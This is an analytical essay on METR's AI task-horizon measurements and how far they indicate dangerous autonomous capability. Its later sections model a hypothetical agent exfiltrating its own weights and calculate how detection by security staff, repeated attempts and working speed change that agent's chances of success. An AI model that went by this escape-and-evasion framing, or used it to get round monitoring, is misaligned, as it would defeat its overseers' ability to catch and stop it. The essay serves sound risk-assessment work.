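# What AI task horizons show and do not show about dangerous autonomous action

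## What does a task horizon measure, and under what conditions?

A task horizon, or time horizon, measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. An agent here means a language model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and runs it step by step. When researchers report a 50% horizon of two hours, they predict that the agent will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which they predict success 80% of the time, is shorter.

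METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons is now widely shared in arguments about the speed of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give part of the motive at the start of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where they raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons of mass destruction on their own, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. They add that many AI developers have committed to basing their safety measures on tests of specific capabilities. But somebody would try to stop a weapons programme or a runaway copy, so how much a horizon shows about these dangers depends on the conditions the agent works in during the tests, as well as on how METR calculates the number.

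### Timing people and running agents

Kwa and colleagues measured task horizons using 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are research engineering problems in machine learning from RE-Bench, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 are single steps of a software developer's work that each take a person 30 seconds or less.

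In the shortest task, which takes a person three seconds, the agent has to say which of four files is a shell script. In a task that takes a person just under an hour, it has to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, without breaking anything the tool already does.

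METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It asks them to work as fast as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They used researchers' estimates for 21 of the HCAST tasks, which had no human timing.

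*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, describes how the organisation tests AI agents. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, pick a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. This step, called elicitation, aims to bring out the most the model can do. They then run the model six separate times on every task in a larger test set (Kwa and colleagues ran eight), and a program scores each run. If a task is scored on a scale, METR converts the score to a pass or a fail using a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers then check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

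### From success rates to a horizon

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ( *β* · (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of completing it. The

values of *h* and *β* are set to fit the curve as closely as possible to the observed passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the change in the agent's odds depends only on the ratio between task lengths, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

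A hypothetical agent has *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the difference of the logarithms is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23, so the agent should complete about 23% of such tasks. For a half-hour task, the same calculation gives +1.2 and a success probability of about 0.77. The 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(*x*) = 0.8, where *x* is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times.

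The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. An agent might therefore reliably complete a project longer than its horizon, depending on the kind of project, while an agent with a much longer horizon might never complete it.

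The curve also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which is only partly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

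### The trend and the latest figures

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date and found exponential growth. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon was doubling roughly every seven months. The paper's regression gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, under the name Time Horizon 1.1, and compared the doubling times from the old and new tasks (METR, 2026).

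| Models in the fit | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the first row, METR had to reuse its old estimates of the models from before 2023, so the agreement there means little. In the other rows, growth is faster on the new suite, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes these shifts mostly to the change of tasks and random noise. Recent press reports use a shorter doubling time than the original seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months, which is close to the 131 days for models since 2023.

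The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR at first reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors writes, in a METR note on how people misread the work, of having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

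METR's suite has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Once an agent passes most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to show precisely at what task length its success rate drops to 50%, and small choices in the analysis start to affect the estimate. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." If an agent's horizon is above 16 hours, the 228 tasks give no good way to tell how far above.

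*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an outside reanalysis, also found the doubling time more reliable than the horizons themselves. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, a possibility that remains untested. The uncertainty in the horizons matters for assessing danger because a claim that an agent cannot yet manage a three-day job depends on the length of its horizon, not on the doubling time.

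METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from tests of public models. Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizons of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so a week-long horizon depends far more on guesses about how long people would take than the horizons of 2025 did.

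### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and the most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. How long an agent can work before it loses track of its task is a separate question.

METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide them up. Agents with fairly short horizons may therefore be able to complete a plan made up of many separable pieces, however many years of human work it would take in total.

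The people in the comparison have the relevant skills but have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a handful of real problems from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less work than an established employee does in a day.

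All these figures come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR's researchers applied the same method to other fields, they found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. According to METR's note on misreadings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. For some sets of tasks, the measure doesn't seem to work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need.

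Even within software and AI research, ordinary work differs from the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on the work their staff give to AI. Faisal reports the 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. I would not rely on the exact ratios, because Naam converted the long estimates from a general index of benchmark scores rather than using horizons that METR measured, and his addendum addresses a complaint that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI does agree about the direction, having reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

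METR's November tests of judgement are consistent with this. METR asked models to design new evaluations it could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few of these tests, and the best models are improving on them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

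### Cooperative and adversarial conditions

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with a definition of success that a program can check. This lets METR compare people and agents fairly, and score about a thousand runs for each new model without a panel of judges. Such tasks can be called cooperative sandbox tasks, meaning test tasks that are solvable, clearly specified and automatically scored, and that run in an isolated environment where nobody tries to stop the agent.

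During METR's runs, no one hunts for the agent or tries to shut it down, and it can take as many steps as its budget allows. METR's reviewers do look for agents that cheat the scoring program, but only after the runs are over, and the result is a corrected score. The original suite also contains five tasks in which the agent must write code that is robust to an adversary, but that adversary acts against the code rather than the agent.

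Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that much real work differs from their test tasks. It is rarely scored automatically, and it often involves other agents, scarce resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. They also found that agents did worse on the "messier" tasks in their suite than on tidier ones of equal length.

Adversarial conditions go further than messy ones because people or systems watch for the agent, respond to it and try to make it fail. Suppose an agent is trying to get into a company's servers while a security team reads the logs. In a sandbox, a wrong password produces an error message and the agent tries something else. On the company's servers, it may also alert the team, which then makes the rest of the task harder by closing the account, changing the other passwords and looking for whoever was responsible.

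Catastrophe-relevant autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human help, plans that could lead to very large harm or lasting loss of human control. Such plans plausibly involve long stretches of technical work in which each step depends on the one before, and horizons are designed to measure the ability to do such work. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as their milestone partly for this reason. They could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm. In 2025, their central estimate was that AI would reach this milestone in mid-2029. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours requires only about two doublings, which would take around seven months at the pace Faisal reports.

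But that milestone refers to a month of software work that nobody is trying to stop. METR could not measure work against defenders just by adding longer tasks to the suite. Every horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and when there are defenders, that time depends on how skilled the defenders are and how soon they notice.

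## Which features of a dangerous plan do horizon tasks leave out?

Suppose an AI agent working inside the company that built it tries to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to servers elsewhere and keep running there. Much of this is ordinary technical work, such as finding the files, writing code to move them and setting up the new machines. A task horizon gives some idea of whether the agent could do that work. But the company logs what the agent does, and every extra day gives its security staff another chance to notice and step in. The agent also cannot undo some of its steps, and it has no money for the new servers.

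Kwa and colleagues had ordinary jobs in mind when they listed how their tasks differ from real work, so their list fits some parts of a dangerous plan better than others.

### Five conditions

When people or programs monitor an agent as it works, the agent has to finish the job and also make each step look legitimate. That takes some knowledge of what the company logs and what its staff regard as normal. Horizon task scoring doesn't reward this, and an agent that solves the task without cheating gets full marks even if its actions would have alarmed any security team.

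Active defenders respond to what they see, so the agent has to guess what they know and plan for what they will do next. In horizon tasks, the surroundings mostly don't change unless the agent changes them, and Kwa and colleagues write that none of the tasks require cooperating or competing with people or other agents. The closest are a handful of tasks on writing code that can withstand an adversary. In reviewing transcripts, Kwa and colleagues found that newer models had improved greatly on a group of tasks that included defeating an opposing strategy, which is some evidence that agents can reason about an opponent. But METR had confirmed that every task in the suite was possible by having a person complete it at least once, whereas an agent facing a real security team may be attempting something impossible.

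Horizon tasks leave out detection risk, the chance that somebody catches the agent before it finishes. This risk forces an agent to balance speed against the attention it attracts, and sometimes to give up a promising approach because trying it would be noticed. A horizon run can end because the agent runs out of time or tokens, but never because someone noticed it, so a failed attempt uses only a little of the budget.

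This matters for interpreting the trend because Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to agents adapting better to their mistakes. Of 31 failed runs they sampled from a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that did not work. For OpenAI's later o1, the count was 2 of 32. The newer models still guessed a lot. In one security puzzle, agents tried one text encoding after another on a file and never ran the standard command that would have identified it. In another task, they guessed at the addresses of a web service and read its documentation only after getting errors.

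Guessing is sensible when errors have no consequences. On a company's servers, however, security staff look for strings of failed requests. Current models may well guess less than those of 2024, but their task horizons would not show the difference.

An agent taking an irreversible action must get it right the first time, and must recognise beforehand that it will have no second try. Very few horizon tasks test this, apart from the risk of submitting an answer too early. Kwa and colleagues explain that this was partly to save money, since successful human times are more expensive to collect on unforgiving tasks. They contrast these tasks with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning.

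The reliability such actions require is also hard to measure. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's success rate would level off at 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

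The last condition is that the agent must win resources such as money, accounts and computing power from others, who want to keep them or get something in return. In a horizon run, METR supplies the machine, the tools and the budget. None of the shortest tasks and few of the HCAST tasks depend on using a limited resource well. Two of those few ask the agent to work out a hidden function, where each probe of the function uses up some of a limited supply. They were among the hardest tasks of their length for the models, but even in these the agent didn't have to compete with anyone for the probes.

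METR did not aim its later additions to the suite at these gaps. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that all 73 tasks METR added in January 2026 came from HCAST, the source of most of the original tasks.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the differences between their tasks and real work matter. They drew up 16 yes-or-no "messiness factors" for describing a task, choosing ones that seemed both typical of real work and likely to affect an agent's performance.

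Four of the factors are about how the agent can tell whether it has done well:

- the scoring is not purely automatic;
- the instructions leave part of the scoring unclear;
- the result also has to serve a purpose that the instructions only imply;
- the agent has to find its own way of checking its answer.

Another five describe the setting:

- it changes even if the agent does nothing;
- the agent has trouble telling its own effects from other causes;
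- the agent cannot easily return to the starting state;
- the agent has to ration something it cannot replace;
- a permanent mistake is fairly likely, meaning that a person with the right background but below-average skill would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work.

Five more are about what the agent has to do:

- seek out information it could not have known;
- coordinate with others, or run several processes at once, in real time;
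- cope with an unusual constraint;
- modify its own code or tools;
- improve its own general abilities.

The remaining two questions are whether the task comes from real life without simplification, and whether other agents or programs will exploit the agent's weak play. The question about weak play is the only one of the 16 that concerns an opponent, and none of them covers whether anyone is watching.

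Two contractors and a researcher labeled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 messiness factors, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Kwa and colleagues then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. They found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

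The 8.1-point figure is best treated as rough. Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors that they expected to give the models of the time trouble. They warn that this may make the link between messiness and failure look stronger than it is, and that the link may predict less well for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the suite has very few that are both short and messy.

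In a small experiment, the researchers also made one task messier. The agent had to find a fact in a collection of research files, and they replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, failed to find them because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it shows that a change that makes work harder for people can make it easier for an agent.

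### When a person has to accept the work

METR has also separately examined one of the differences, that a program scores the tasks. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The researchers scored the agent's work automatically, using tests that the developers had written and the agent had not seen. They also read one attempt on each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could accept it as it stood.

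The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points, which is about what its one-hour horizon would suggest. None of the 15 attempts the researchers read was acceptable as it stood, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes.

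This was a small test of one model with a basic scaffold, and the people judging the work did not maintain the projects. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed some of these problems. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, covering 95 issues and five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the models' approval rates against that figure, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

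The approval rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR treats this as weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only the leading models of each period are counted. The agents had just one try, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work.

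It is unclear how much of this gap would carry over to a dangerous plan. An agent stealing files does not need to document its code, so some of the failings that led maintainers to reject a change would not hinder it. But the agents did worst on requirements that the tests did not check, and leaving no trace is that kind of requirement. Maintainers are also easier to satisfy than a security team in that they want the change to work and apply the same standards to whoever wrote it.

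### The charge of unrealism

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, that all this makes the horizon chart close to worthless. He points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Because those tasks are the more realistic ones, he thinks there is a strong case for treating that result as METR's main finding.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that around a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that Witkin could identify in the horizon suite, 11 had public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks themselves were public. He objects to the human completion times as well, because METR recruited people largely through its own network and paid them by the hour. He thinks these flaws compound and that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from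 the result.

Witkin is right that success on messy tasks was low, but the 30% figure is weaker evidence than he suggests. The messier tasks are also longer, which explains part of the shortfall, and the figure describes models that are now well over a year old. If success on messy tasks was rising as fast as success on tidy ones, a low success rate doesn't show that the chart is uninformative.

One reader replied under the article that the chart clearly contains some information, and that critics should write down exactly where they expect the trend to fail. Witkin's best answer is that the true growth in horizons would be slower if experts would have been much faster on the long tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not test whether the skill of METR's people varied with the difficulty of the tasks.

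In a January note answering general criticisms of the chart, Kwa concedes several limitations. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection. Any task that a program can score can also serve as a training exercise, and AI companies train their models heavily on such exercises. To make scorable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' exercises. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. No task involves interacting with a person, so Kwa sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with or without a manager's feedback.

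He still considers the horizon an intuitive way to compare AI with people, and he stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks. He thinks the most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that horizons would reach a working month around 2030, rather than any particular model's horizon. Growth has since been faster than that projection assumed.

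Both sides of this dispute are mostly arguing about ordinary work. Witkin mainly asks whether the chart shows that AI will soon replace software engineers, and Kwa defends claims about software and research. Even if METR fixed everything Witkin complains about by using realistic tasks, unpublished solutions and a large random sample of engineers, the suite could still include nobody trying to stop the agent.

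### Why an opponent is different from a mess

An opponent looks for the problems an agent handles badly, whereas the problems in a messy task arise by accident. A server may go down in the middle of a job, for example, regardless of how well the agent handles outages. But a security team that sees an agent struggling with one kind of login can require that login everywhere, and can keep changing the defences until the agent fails.

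The messiness result could be extended to opponents by treating them as another source of mess, though this may not be justified. By the definitions above, the plan to copy a model's weights out of a company would probably score at least 10, nearly seven points above the average horizon task. Under that assumption, each extra point would lower the agent's success rate by 8.1 percentage points, putting it about 55 points below what the length of the work suggests. An agent that would complete work of that length 80% of the time in a sandbox would then carry out the plan about 25% of the time.

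I don't think this estimate is worth much. No task in the data scored above 8, and the straight line soon gives impossible answers, such as a success rate below zero for an agent that would succeed 50% of the time in a sandbox. A bigger problem is that an opponent who exploits weak play adds one point to the score, the same as an unusual constraint, so the estimate is the same for an excellent security team as for one that never reads its logs.

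An opponent also connects these factors. In a messy task, the surroundings may change and a mistake may be permanent for unrelated reasons, but an opponent changes the surroundings in response to what the agent does and makes a small mistake permanent by acting on it.

An average success rate is also much less informative when the agent or defenders can influence which route a plan takes. Suppose there are four routes and the agent can manage three. If the route is random, the agent succeeds 75% of the time. If defenders know which route it can't manage and block the other three, it always fails. If the agent knows which route to avoid and nobody is paying attention, it always succeeds. Real agents' abilities are uneven too, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed.

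Agents' rate of improvement on messy tasks is somewhat better evidence than their level of performance on them. They improved as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones, which suggests that they were gaining general skills rather than learning the quirks of tidy tasks. Some of those skills, such as seeking out information and recovering from surprises, would also help against an opponent.

But the difficulty of a messy task stays the same over time, so a more capable agent gets a higher score. Defenders can improve too, partly by using the same AI models. An agent's chance of beating them depends on the gap between its abilities and theirs, which could stay constant or even shrink while horizons double several times. To find out, researchers have to test agents on the skills needed against an opponent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents as significantly weaker on challenges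 that required strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries, even though they could already complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks.

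## How does the risk of being caught change the odds of a long plan?

To estimate roughly how much defenders matter, we need to know how quickly an agent's chance of success falls as a plan gets longer, and how quickly its chance of being caught rises. METR's logistic curve describes the fall in success, but it is awkward to combine with detection. A simpler curve makes the calculation easy, though researchers disagree about whether it is right.

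### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes in human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. A constant hazard produces the same curve as radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, *T*, is the agent's half-life. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

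*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

The horizon at another success rate *p* is *t* = *T* · log₂(1/*p*), which comes from setting 2^(−*t*/*T*) equal to *p* and solving for *t*. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. The agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of just over five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach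 any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. He judged that his curve fitted METR's published results for six agents about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, whereas Ord's curve predicts about a third.

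### Is the hazard really constant?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*, to Ord's formula: *S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as a task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He withdrew the constant hazard and concluded that agents do better on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than his first model predicted.

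But Ord had pointed out a problem with this kind of inference in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks in a test and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate on one-hour tasks is 73%. If the hazard were constant and the same for all tasks, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 53% at two hours, 28% at four and 8% at eight. The actual averages are 58%, 45% and 36%. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are from the easier half.

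Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that neither METR's type of curve nor Hamilton's, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same task. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as a single run of a two-hour task. For the median leading model in METR's newer data, both runs succeeded more often than that, matching a single run of a task lasting about 1 hour 26 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard.

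Zhao's result depends on the data. In METR's original data, the evidence went against a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models. In the newer data, it did so for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Even a solid result could also be explained by a task's difficulty for an agent growing faster than the time it takes a person. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

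Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or old, on simple artificial tasks. Of three candidate curves, the one with a constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. A constant chance of failure per link would predict 76% for 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

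Unnoticed mistakes could make the hazard rise as a plan goes on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs whose outcome depended on a single first mistake, and found that the agent never recovered in 69.5% of them and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent as moving between three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. In that model, long-run survival depends mainly on how readily the agent detects its errors and recovers from them.

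So it is unclear whether the hazard rises or falls over time, and a constant hazard is a reasonable middle assumption for a rough calculation.

### Adding the chance of detection

Detection can have a half-life too. Let *D* be the amount of work after which defenders would have caught half of the agents attempting a plan, if none of the agents failed for other reasons. The chance that nobody has caught an agent by time *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*D*). If failure and detection are independent, the chance of avoiding both is the product:

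2^(−*t*/*T*) × 2^(−*t*/*D*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*′), where 1/*T*′ = 1/*T* + 1/*D*

*T*′ is the agent's horizon under observation, and it is always shorter than both *T* and *D*.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the detection half-life is eight hours, and the plan would take a skilled person 40 hours.

- With nobody opposing it, the agent has to last 40/16 = 2.5 half-lives. Its chance of success is 2^(−2.5), or about 18%.
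- To escape detection it has to last 40/8 = 5 half-lives, and 2^(−5) is about 3.1%.
- The chance of doing both is 2^(−7.5), or about 0.55%.

The formula for *T*′ gives the same answer. Since 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16, the horizon under observation is 5 hours 20 minutes, and 40 hours is 7.5 times that.

Detection makes the plan 32 times less likely to succeed, and a longer task horizon recovers only a little of the loss:

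| 50% horizon (*T*) | No detection | *D* = 40 hours | *D* = 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 18% | 8.8% | 0.55% |
| 32 hours | 42% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 64 hours | 65% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% | 3.1% |

An agent that never made a technical mistake would still fail 97% of the time in the last column. The disputed shape of the hazard affects the odds less than the detection half-life, *D*, does. With *k* at 0.6, the value Ord now thinks typical, the 16-hour agent would have a 30% chance of success if unopposed and a 0.94% chance if *D* were eight hours. The second figure is less than double the original estimate, whereas raising *D* to 40 hours multiplies the estimate by 16.

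Task horizons are in human working time, but the chance of detection depends on clock time. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, which gives defenders less time to catch them. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it finishes the 40-hour plan in ten hours. With a detection half-life of eight clock hours, it would have a 42% chance of escaping notice and a 7.4% chance of succeeding overall.

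Figures for ordinary computer intrusions suggest that *D* can be much longer. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Mandiant, a security company that investigates breaches, puts the median time that intruders spent in a network before detection at 14 days in 2025. With a half-life of 14 days, defenders would catch the ten-hour plan only 2% of the time, and its overall chance of success would be 17%, almost the same as with no defenders. The 14-day figure would be a poor guide to an AI developer that monitors its own agents, since a program that reads every action could raise an alarm within seconds. It also excludes intrusions that were never found. Still, these examples suggest that the effect of monitoring could range from a 32-fold reduction in the odds to almost no reduction.

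### A hundred tries

A 0.55% chance of success becomes substantial if the agent can keep trying. The chance that a hundred independent attempts all fail is (1 − 0.0055)^100, or about 0.58, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 42%.

Attacks on a hundred unrelated companies come closest to the case where being caught by one target doesn't change the agent's chances against the others. This requires that the companies do not share warnings and that nobody can stop the agent, for example because it runs on a downloaded model on machines its targets can't reach.

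Repeated tries at the *same* target are less independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated runs at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In the extreme case, the agent would, without opposition, always succeed at 18% of such plans and never at the rest. A single try would still have a 0.55% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds would be only about 17%, because repetition doesn't help with a plan that the agent can't carry out.

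Now suppose that the first detection ends the whole campaign. Each try can end in success, in detection or in a failure that nobody notices, and only an unnoticed failure allows another try. The detection half-life is half as long as the agent's own, so detection is twice as likely as failure at any moment, and two thirds of unsuccessful tries end in detection. The chances for each try are therefore 0.55% for success, 66.3% for detection and 33.1% for an unnoticed failure. Adding up the chances of success on the first try, the second and so on gives

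0.55% × (1 + 0.331 + 0.331² + …) = 0.55% / (1 − 0.331) ≈ 0.83%

Three tries already bring the chance to 0.80%, so planning a hundred or a million makes almost no difference.

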